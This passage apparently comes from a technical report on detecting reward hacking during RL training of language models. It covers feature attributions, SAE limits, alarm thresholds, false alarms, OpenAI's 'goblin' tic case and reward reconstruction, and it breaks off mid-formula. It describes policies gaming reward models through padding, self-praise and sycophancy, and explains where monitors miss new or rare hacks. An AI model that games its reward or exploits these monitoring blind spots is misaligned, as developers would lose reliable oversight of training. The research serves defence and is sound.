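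The large early effects are also hard to interpret. A swap that moves the score by 30 points, almost five times the average gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair, probably does more than remove the preferred response's advantage. It may leave the later layers with a mixture of two texts, unlike anything the model processed in training.

Each correlation also comes from a single preference pair. Swapping all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair on a high-end GPU, while computing the contributions took about 10 seconds. With so few pairs, a handful of extreme blocks can change the conclusion. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, for example, the ordinary correlation between contributions and effects was 0.42, but the rank correlation was 0.125.

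More importantly for monitoring, Nadaf tested blocks, not named features such as length. When a policy shortens an answer, every block that responds to length changes at once, so one block can't mask the effect by compensating for another. Features read from the last hidden state have a different problem, which is that the policy can change only the text. Because the reward head is linear, deleting such a feature from the state lowers the score by exactly its contribution, apart from the rescaling step. But deleting a closing assurance from the text may also change the features for length, politeness and completeness, and the assurance feature's contribution doesn't include those changes. Nadaf's result is therefore a good reason to test feature attributions, but it doesn't show that they fail.

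### Correlated features

Regression can also mislead a monitor, even when the reward is perfectly linear. Suppose that

$$r = 0.5\,L + 0.2\,C$$

where $L$ is length and $C$ is expressed confidence, both standardized so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If long answers also tend to sound confident, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, a regression on length alone gives length credit for some of the effect of confidence:

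$$b_L = 0.5 + 0.2\rho = 0.62, \qquad b_C = 0.2 + 0.5\rho = 0.50$$

Now suppose that during training the policy starts to pad hedged answers as much as confident ones, so that the correlation disappears. The coefficients become:

| Regression | Coefficient | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Length | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Confidence only | Confidence | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Both features | Length | 0.50 | 0.50 |
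| Both features | Confidence | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Developers would conclude from the separate regressions that the reward for confidence had fallen by 60%, even though the reward model had not changed. If the correlation instead rose from 0 to 0.6, the coefficient for confidence would more than double and could set off a false alarm.

A joint regression solves the problem here because both features are on the list and the reward is linear. If nobody had listed confidence, the regression would still assign 0.62 to length. The joint estimate also becomes less precise as the features become more correlated, because fewer responses have one without the other. With the same number of responses and the same noise, its standard error grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.6 and 3.2 at 0.95. If a policy's padding and confidence always occur together, it is hard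 to tell from its own outputs which of the two earns the reward. Rewriting can still separate them, because the rewriter can produce the missing combinations.

Separate regressions are still useful for forecasting. The formula for the optimal policy implies that, as the KL penalty $\beta$ weakens, the average of a feature $\phi$ over the responses to a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \tilde R)$$

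For a standardized feature, this covariance equals the coefficient from the separate regression. As long as the correlation stays at 0.6, confidence will therefore spread at a rate of 0.50, of which 0.30 is due only to its association with length. A monitor could report both coefficients, using the separate one to predict which features will spread and the joint one to estimate which features themselves raise the reward model's score.

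Developers should also keep each feature's units fixed throughout training. If they restandardize length at every training step and its standard deviation falls from 100 tokens to 50, the length coefficient will halve even though each extra token still adds the same reward.

### Limits of SAE features

The SAE's reconstruction error leaves part of each score unexplained, but even a small error doesn't show that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features appeared in 6% of samples and others in only a few per million. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the TopK type, which *reward-lens* uses, recovered 43%.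 Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

This bias toward frequent features makes new reward hacks harder to detect, because they are rare at first. An SAE trained on earlier responses may have no feature for a new hack. The points from the hack would then appear in the error term, or under a related feature with a misleading name.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on two real language models while keeping some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well researchers could use the features to edit the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). But one version, which matched the fully trained SAE on interpretability, let each feature direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at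 0.8 or above. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this limit still leaves room to learn a good deal, which makes the comparison less damning. Even so, the scores evidently don't show whether an SAE has found the features that the model uses.

A feature can also score well for interpretability while responding only to particular tokens. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, another language model could explain these features about as well as features from a trained model. But the features from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Before developers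 accept a feature as representing flattery, they should therefore check that it doesn't just respond to a particular word, such as "great".

A feature may also miss many examples of the concept it represents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that also activated it. In an SAE with about a million features, they found 1,347 that were highly interpretable. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages that failed to activate the feature resembled the originals about as closely as those that succeeded. In a blind test, people rated 79% of 62 failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages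 that did activate the feature.

Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known reason is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, so that a feature for mathematics does not activate when a feature for algebra does. The true averages could be lower, since Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. A monitor that tracks a single feature for flattery might therefore show a decline in flattery when the policy has only changed its wording.

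Even a feature that responds reliably may track the wrong property. Nagilla and colleagues found that their apparent reasoning features mostly tracked whether a solution was finished. They also got a separation score of 0.79 between high-reward and low-reward solutions, where 0 means the groups overlap completely and 1 means they are fully apart, but they computed it on features they had selected for separating those same solutions. For all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Anyone who picks the most suspicious features and evaluates them on the same rollouts will get a similarly inflated result.

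Completeness may not be the only confound in their data. A simple classifier that used only the wording of the solutions had an AUROC of 0.84, and removing digits and answer markers lowered this only to 0.83. The two groups must therefore have differed in other ways, perhaps in topic or vocabulary. Controlling for a boxed answer and a closed reasoning section would not be enough to isolate features for reasoning quality.

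### What the impossibility results rule out

Some general-purpose methods attribute a model's output directly to its input features. SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected output. Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline input to the actual one in small steps and adds up the effect of each feature along the way. Both are complete, meaning the attributions sum to the difference between the actual output and a baseline output, which is the average output for SHAP and the output at the baseline input for Integrated Gradients. Both are also linear, so if the features don't interact, each gets the attribution it would get on its own.

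These properties sound desirable, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with both of them can be no better than guessing at showing how a model responds to a feature near a given input. For any attribution and any local behavior, they can construct a model that has both. Let sensitivity be the lowest rate, over all the models in question, at which a test detects that a feature matters, and let specificity be the lowest rate at which it correctly says that a feature doesn't. Then any test that uses only the attribution must satisfy

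$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A test guaranteed to detect 90% of real dependences can be guaranteed to correctly report no dependence in at most 10% of the cases where none exists. Guessing at random, with a 90% chance of reporting a dependence, achieves the same rates.

An attribution measured against a baseline may not show how the score would respond to a small change in a feature. Suppose length is the only feature and the baseline is a 100-token answer. If a reward model's score rises by 1 point between 100 and 300 tokens and then stays flat, a 400-token answer gets an attribution of 1 point for length, but making it slightly longer or shorter doesn't change its score. If the score instead rises by 2 points between 100 and 250 tokens and then falls steadily to its starting level at 400, the same answer gets an attribution of zero, even though cutting 50 tokens would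 raise its score by about 0.67 points.

For a monitor, the baseline should again be the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Attributing 1 point to length correctly describes how the 400-token response compares with a 100-token one. But that figure would mislead a monitor if all the policy's current responses were between 350 and 450 tokens long, because length would then have no effect on which of them score above average.

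Correlated features can add a further error. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one version of SHAP, which estimates missing features from the known ones, can assign substantial credit to features that don't affect the model's output. Suppose the reward rises by 1 point per standard deviation of length and confidence has no effect, but length and confidence have a correlation of 0.6. Take a response that is one standard deviation above average in both. If SHAP adds length first, length gets the full point. If it adds confidence first, the expected length rises by 0.6 standard deviations, so confidence gets 0.6 points and length gets the remaining 0.4. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives length 0.7 points and confidence 0.3, although removing the confident wording would leave the score unchanged.

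The theorem concerns the worst case within sets of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, so it poses no problem for splitting a score at the reward head, but the score is not a linear function of the text. Attributions may still be more reliable for real reward models than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions for networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but not for reward models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's response to small changes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

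The proposed remedy is to query the model many times near the input in question. In one example, testing whether a model responds to any of ten features takes about 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate above 90%, assuming that the model's output changes no faster than its inputs. Counterfactual rewriting applies the same idea with far fewer queries because it tests only a few specific edits, and its results apply only to those edits.

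### Sanity checks

Some attribution methods give plausible results that depend little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that seem to drive a classifier's output. They compared maps before and after replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output. They also compared maps from networks trained on real labels and on shuffled ones. Plain gradients changed substantially, as a sound method's results should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird in a largely random network, although the signs of its values no longer matched those from the trained network.

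The same check would work for reward models. Developers could shuffle the winners and losers in the preference data, train a second reward model on the result, and run the attribution method on both models. If the method finds the same reward for flattery in both, the finding probably reflects the method, the set of responses, or the language model that wrote the explanations. It could also come from the base model, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some of their base model's preferences. Developers should therefore also measure how the shuffled model scores rewritten answers, rather than assume it has no biases.

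*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomization test also depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed too when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A check on reward models should therefore use responses in which length, confidence and formatting vary separately. If they all rise together, attributions for two very different models may look alike.

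Attributions may not help people find a bias that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to medical X-rays and pictures of dogs, so that each signal appeared with only one label in the training data. Methods that highlight parts of the image found the tag if it was present in the test image, but struggled with the blur. They also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag when the model didn't use it. On images without the tag, they gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the models that relied on it.

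The same work included a study in which 200 participants saw a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and said whether they would recommend the model. Participants who had not been warned about spurious signals did not reliably reject faulty models with any of the methods. Those who had been warned did so reliably only when they used a method that tests named concepts. A monitor with a good list of features could likewise work well for those features and still give developers false confidence about everything else.

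*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, finding that explanations contain significant information about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, even if nobody knows the signal in advance. The two results are compatible, because people may fail to notice a pattern that a program could detect. A program that compares attributions across thousands of rollouts might therefore do better than the participants. Both studies used images, so this would need testing on reward models.

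### Tests before use

Developers can test an attribution method on their own reward model before they rely on it, most directly by planting a bias of known size. For regression and rewriting, a single line of code can add, say, 0.3 points to the score of every response containing a list. The attribution for lists should then rise by 0.3 and the others should stay the same. Methods that use the model's internal activations need the bias in the weights, so developers would have to alter some of the preference data and retrain a copy of the model.

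Developers who plant a bias in a copy of the reward model should then confirm that the copy has it. Adebayo and colleagues counted a classifier as relying on a planted signal only if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images to the associated label, and as clean only if it moved fewer than 10%. The equivalent test for a reward model is to add the planted feature to new responses and measure the change in score. Planting biases of several sizes would show the smallest one that the method can detect. At least one bias should favor a feature that tends to accompany real quality, as length often does, because that is the case a regression is most likely to get wrong. The people who run the monitor shouldn't know which biases their colleagues planted.

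The next test compares attributions with interventions on real rollouts. For each feature, developers can rewrite a few hundred responses to remove it, rescore them, and plot the measured change against the attributed one. They should compare the sizes of the changes as well as their ranking. If a method attributes 0.4 points to flattery whenever removing it lowers the score by 0.1, the ranking may be perfect even though every estimate is four times too large. The sample should include rollouts with low attributions, because developers can't find what the method misses by testing only the rollouts it flags. The results for *RewardExplainer* suggest that many methods would do poorly on this test. Even for its best explainers, adding the named behavior raised the score only 53% to 65% of the time, and removing it lowered the score 46% to 59% of the time.

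An attribution should also stay about the same when the response is paraphrased. Developers can test this by rewording a response without changing its meaning or its use of the feature, then computing the attribution again. Some change is legitimate, because the reward model may respond to the new wording, but an attribution that changes when the score doesn't is a warning sign. Suppose the score stays at 3.0 but the contribution of an assurance feature falls from 0.30 points to zero, while a neighboring feature rises from zero to 0.28. The reward for assurance has hardly changed, and grouping the two features would fix the problem. If the points instead move to an unrelated feature or to the error term, the attribution isn't stable enough to track.

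Finally, the monitor should not flag a control feature that has no effect on the score. The easiest control is a random label attached to each response, and any alarm it triggers is due to chance. A stricter control is a harmless property of the text that is correlated with a real bias. If the regression example left out length, a property with no effect on the score would still get a coefficient of 0.30 if it had a correlation of 0.6 with length and none with confidence. Developers can confirm that the property has no effect by rewriting responses to change it. They can also run the monitor on a reward model without the bias, which is how Adebayo and colleagues found their false alarms.

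Passing these tests once is not enough for a monitor that runs throughout training, because the correlations between features, the wording of the responses and the set of active SAE features all change with the policy, even if the reward model stays frozen. Developers would have to repeat at least the intervention and control tests on recent rollouts, especially after the attributions change suddenly.

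## Turning attributions into an alarm during training

An attribution explains one score, but developers watching a training run need to know whether the policy is starting to hack the reward. A monitor therefore has to combine the attributions of thousands of rollouts into a few numbers that developers can track across training steps. Three such numbers are easy to confuse. A feature's prevalence is how often it appears in the rollouts. Its contribution is how many points the reward model adds for it. Its within-group share is how much of the difference in reward between rollouts for the same prompt comes from it.

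### Prevalence, payoff and share

A feature can be common without affecting training, because the reward model may not reward it. A large reward doesn't guarantee an effect either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers add a known bias to an LLM judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and gave it a 0.5-point bonus for one of four shortcuts, such as praising its own answer. They tried each shortcut on two datasets. Hacking never emerged in two of the eight combinations, although the bonus was the same in all eight. The researchers suspect that the policy produced the shortcuts in those two cases too rarely to learn from the bonus.

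The within-group share comes closest to what drives learning because GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so raising one rollout's advantage must lower others.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how prevalence and payoff combine in the covariance that determines how fast a feature spreads. Let $p$ be the prevalence of a yes-or-no feature among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, and let $d$ be the average reward of responses with the feature minus that of responses without it. For a strong KL penalty $\beta$, the optimal policy's prevalence changes by about

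$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,d$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the responses have the feature and shrinks toward zero as the feature becomes very rare or universal. The table illustrates this, assuming that the feature's effect on the reward is the only reason for the gap $d$ and that the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to the feature.

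| Prevalence | Payoff | Within-group share | $p(1-p)\,d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1% | 0.05 |

The first and third rows pose a problem for an alarm because the share is low when a hack is new, peaks while it spreads, and falls again once nearly every rollout contains it. A developer who looked only at the latest value could mistake a run where the hack has fully spread for a healthy one, so the monitor has to record the share over time and show the hack's prevalence next to it. Length is less prone to this problem because padded answers can keep growing, and differing in length, until they hit a limit.

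Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. They then had a different model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Picking among finished answers optimizes less strongly than training does, but the result is another reason to measure how much a behavior raises the score on each prompt.

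The formula holds only for weak optimization. Shapira and colleagues show that under stronger optimization, a few responses with very high rewards can make a feature more common even if responses with that feature score lower on average. A monitor should therefore also check how common the feature is among the top-scoring rollouts.

### A worked group

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and an attribution method estimates how many points each gained from its length:

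| Rollout | Reward | Points from length | Reward minus average | Length points minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.45 |

If $c_k$ is the contribution of feature $k$ and $r$ is the reward, the within-group share is

$$s_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_k, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

The covariance is the average of the last two columns multiplied row by row, which is 0.195. The variance is the average square of the fourth column, 0.29. The share is 0.195 / 0.29, or about 0.67, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in reward within this group.

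The same split applies to the advantages. Rollout 1 has an advantage of 1.30, of which 0.84 comes from length and 0.46 from everything else. In the raw scores, length supplies 0.55 of the average 1.3 points, or 42%. That percentage would drop to 24% if the reward model added a point to every response's score, but the within-group share would stay at 0.67.

If the contributions add up to the reward, the shares of all the features, including the unexplained remainder, add up to 1. Individual shares can still be negative or exceed 1. For example, if one of two rollouts gains 1.0 point from length and the other gains 0.4 from accuracy, their rewards differ by 0.6, and the shares of that difference are 1.67 for length and −0.67 for accuracy. In this case the reward for length outweighs the reward for accuracy, which is worth a separate alarm.

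Errors in the attributions carry over to the share. If rewriting shows that the true effect of length is a quarter of its attributed effect, the share falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

The share also describes only the reward, not the whole update. A policy learns some features more easily than others. One CHERRL shortcut required a rigid output format, which the model managed in only 66% of trials when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other shortcuts. During training on one dataset, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 points. Responses can also grow longer while the share for length stays near zero, because GRPO has its own length bias. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces this bias to the way standard GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens.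 A wrong answer of 400 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty per token of an equally bad answer of 100 tokens.

### From one group to a whole run

The right way to average shares over many prompts depends on the algorithm. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a GRPO group add up to about the group's size, unless the rewards are almost identical. Groups with large and small differences in reward therefore have about equal weight in the update, so a plain average of their shares is reasonable. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so groups with larger differences in reward have more weight. The appropriate average is then the sum of the covariances over all groups divided by the sum of the variances.

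The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a second prompt has a share of 0.10 for length, but its rewards have a hundredth of the worked group's variance. The plain average of the two shares is 0.39, while the weighted average is 0.67. Groups with tiny differences in reward also have unreliable shares, because small attribution errors can exceed those differences. These groups still affect the policy under standard GRPO, so reporting them separately would be better than dropping them.

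Developers should also track the variance itself. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. The minimum time for a given gain in reward grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, which is another reason to compute these quantities on current rollouts instead of a fixed test set.

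### Why a high share doesn't prove hacking

The longer answers in the worked group may have been better. Suppose reviewers who never see the rewards grade the four rollouts 8, 7, 5 and 4 out of ten. The reward model then favored the better answers, although it may have relied on length to do so. If the grades are instead 6, 7, 7 and 6, quality has no linear relationship with length, and two-thirds of the policy's advantage comes from something the reviewers don't value. Developers can also shorten the longest answers and ask the reviewers to grade them again, to tell padding from useful detail.

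The check has to be independent of the reward. Developers could use human reviewers, tasks with known answers, or a judge whose weaknesses differ from the reward model's. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update lacked this independence because they relied partly on user approval.

CHERRL includes such a check in its experiment. Its proxy reward is an ordinary judge's score plus the bonus, so the ordinary score can serve as a clean reference. Hacking is considered to begin at the first step where the average gap between proxy and clean reward exceeds a threshold and the shortcut is also common enough among outputs that score at least 0.99. A real monitor could copy this rule by requiring both a high share for a spurious feature and an independent quality measure that has stopped rising. But a clean reference would be harder to get, since nobody can subtract an unknown bias from a real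 judge's score.

A single early check could be falsely reassuring. For the first 60 steps of each run, before hacking began, the CHERRL researchers compared the odds that a successful output contained the shortcut with the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means that the shortcut tends to accompany success. In the two runs that rewarded self-praise, the ratios were 0.53 and 0.57, and hacking began no earlier than step 460. In the three runs with ratios from 0.91 to 1.09, it began between steps 68 and 116. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that when a shortcut often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, and the policy soon has many chances to receive the reward model's bonus for it. The hacks that start earliest may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from improvement at first, so developers need to repeat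 the quality check as the feature spreads.

### OpenAI's goblins

The closest production case began in November 2025, when users complained that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.1 sounded oddly familiar in conversation, and the company started looking into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still uncommon enough that the increases didn't look alarming.

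The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions called for playful language. These responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It favored the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how often an output with either word outscored one without, or by how much.

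Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between tasks, much as a GRPO group does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". A response that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would show how much of the advantage came from the word itself.

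OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs with the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions also grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common in rollouts, some of these rollouts were used for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model then used the words more readily. A monitor that computed shares only for ordinary prompts would have found no reward for goblins, even as they became more common.

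OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex. OpenAI had to resort to instructing the finished model. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

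A live monitor might have caught this earlier, but probably not through the within-group share. If 1% of rollouts mention goblins and each mention earns 0.2 points, the share is about 0.04% under the assumptions of the earlier table. The growing prevalence of goblins was a much clearer signal. Developers could compare word frequencies between successive versions of the policy, then run the same-task comparison on any word that spreads quickly. This would help with a problem that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares to whack-a-mole, in which monitoring length or formatting catches known weaknesses but new ones keep appearing. It would also produce false alarms. When OpenAI looked for related tics, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

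### Baselines, thresholds and false alarms

The first steps of a run are a safe baseline for an alarm only if the policy isn't already showing the behavior the alarm should catch. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data already contained goblins, so a baseline from its first reinforcement learning steps could have made them look normal. Developers should therefore also compare the policy with an older model or with text that people wrote. An earlier run is useful too, but hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in the CHERRL runs, so one run without hacking in its first 200 steps is weak evidence that the next will be the same. *SimHack* (2026) aims to predict, before training starts, when hacking will begin, which could help developers decide when to check most often.

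Even with a clean reference, the estimated onset depends on the thresholds. The CHERRL analysis covered 12 combinations, with reward gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 points and shortcut rates of 15% to 30%. The estimate moved by only 4 steps in one run, but by 142 steps in the run with the format shortcut, which spread gradually.

Thresholds for single rollouts face a different problem, which is that hacked rollouts are rare at first. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 rollouts are hacked, and that a detector flags 80% of hacked rollouts and 5% of clean ones. It will flag 80 of the 100 hacked rollouts and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 14% of its flags are right. These error rates are realistic. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its monitors' thresholds at false-positive rates of 5% and 3.5%. The next table shows how the result changes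 if the detector still catches 80% of hacked rollouts:

| Hacked rollouts | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80 | about 50 | 62% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 30% | 5% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |

The second row is optimistic, since a stricter threshold usually misses more hacks. Detectors' measured accuracy in practice is a separate question and depends on the experiment.

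A detector that is unreliable for single rollouts can still reveal a trend. In the first row it flags 5.75% of all rollouts, compared with 5% in a clean run. With 10,000 independent rollouts, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. If $f$ is the share of rollouts flagged, $F$ the false-positive rate and $R$ the share of hacked rollouts that the detector catches, the estimated prevalence of hacking is

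$$\hat p = \frac{f - F}{R - F}$$

which gives 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%. But the estimate depends on $F$ staying the same. If the policy changes its style harmlessly and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 5.75%, the monitor will report the same 1% of hacking when there is none. Developers therefore need to recheck the false-positive rate on recent rollouts that reviewers have found to be clean. Rollouts for the same prompt also resemble each other, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent responses.

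Checking many features at frequent intervals produces more false alarms. If developers check 20 features 100 times during a run, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about 20 false alarms. They can reduce this number by averaging over neighboring steps or by waiting until several checks in a row exceed the threshold, but hacking can increase in the meantime. With a check every 50 steps, requiring three in a row delays the alarm by 100 steps. In all but one of the CHERRL runs with hacking, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. A sensible compromise is to investigate briefly after a single high reading and require stronger evidence before stopping the run.

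### Computing cost

Nadaf timed *reward-lens* on one A100 graphics processor, with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The times below for larger samples assume that the cost grows in proportion:

| Analysis | Nadaf's time | Time for 64 rollouts (32 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the score through the layers | 5 seconds per pair | about 3 minutes |
| Contributions of all blocks | 10 seconds per pair | about 5 minutes |
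| Swapping all 64 blocks | 30 minutes per pair | 16 hours |

Computing contributions for a batch of 1,024 rollouts would take about 85 minutes on one processor, which is too slow to do at every step. Computing them for a sample of 64 rollouts every 50 steps is feasible. If a training step takes five minutes, this would add about 2% to the running time, even if training paused for it. Swapping blocks is practical only for a few pairs after an alarm.

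Much of the time spent computing contributions is probably avoidable. The library runs the reward model on each response and copies its activations to ordinary memory, but training already runs the reward model to score every rollout. A purpose-built monitor could save the blocks' outputs at the last token during that scoring and multiply them by the reward head's weights. For an SAE scorecard, running an encoder with 65,536 features takes about 268 million multiplications per response, less than 0.01% of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to read 500 tokens.

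Nadaf also reports that scanning for five biases takes about five minutes with the ten pairs of responses that come with the library. However, Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias, and at the same rate, the 150 pairs needed for five biases would take about 75 minutes. The proposed alarm would go off if the reward model started rewarding a bias it used to penalize, which can happen only while developers are still changing the model.

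Rewriting samples is also affordable. At the price Reber and colleagues paid for movie reviews, rewriting 200 rollouts twice for each of ten features would cost about $5, or roughly $100 for 20 checks during a run. Longer responses would cost more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related framework, Evaluator Stress Tests, which makes controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training to see how the evaluator responds. But the CHERRL researchers note that the framework was tested on DPO training and on systems other than language models, which leaves rubric-based reinforcement learning largely unexplored.

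Human review may cost more than computing. If a reviewer needs two minutes per rollout, checking all 575 flags in the 1% example would take about 19 hours. A random sample of 50 flags would take less than two hours and should contain about seven hacked rollouts, enough for the reviewer to see what the policy is doing and decide whether to investigate the alarm further.

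## How well such signals have detected hacking in experiments

Researchers have tested several detectors that resemble parts of the proposed alarm, but none of the tests below used named features during training. The most complete test of attribution as a detector starts after training.

### Reconstructing a reward from behavior

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, don't use the reward model that trained the policy. They need only responses from the policy before and after training, and look for a reward that would explain the change. If training turned a starting policy $\pi_0$ into a policy $\pi_E$ by the optimum formula, then

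$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The more training raised a response's probability, the higher its reconstructed reward. To learn $R$, the researchers showed a small network five responses to each prompt, one from the trained policy and four from the starting policy. The network gave each response a score $R_i$ and learned to pick out the trained policy's response, using the probabilities

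$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

The constant cancels here, so nobody has to compute it. Reconstruction improved with more data up to about 50,000 examples and then leveled off.

The researchers tested the method on policies they had trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed reward agreed with the original about which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original trained policies, as judged by GPT-4, where 50% would mean no difference. The new policies still did not behave identically to the originals. In one test, the new policy's KL divergence from the original trained policy was 0.024, about half the starting model's 0.046.

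A reconstructed reward describes what the policy learned, which may differ from what the reward model rewarded. If the reward model favors flattery but the policy never discovered this, the reconstruction can't reveal the bias. This suits a detector of exploitation, because the policy can't have exploited a bias it never discovered. If GRPO's own length bias made responses longer, the reconstruction will include a reward for length even if the reward model gave none, so developers should test a suspicious feature on the original reward model before trying to repair that model.

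### The hacking index

To find the features behind hacking, Beigi and colleagues split the reconstructed reward with an SAE and computed a hacking index for each feature. Let $\bar H_i$ be the average contribution of feature $i$ over a set of known hacked responses, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ the mean and standard deviation of its contribution over the responses used to train the SAE. The index is

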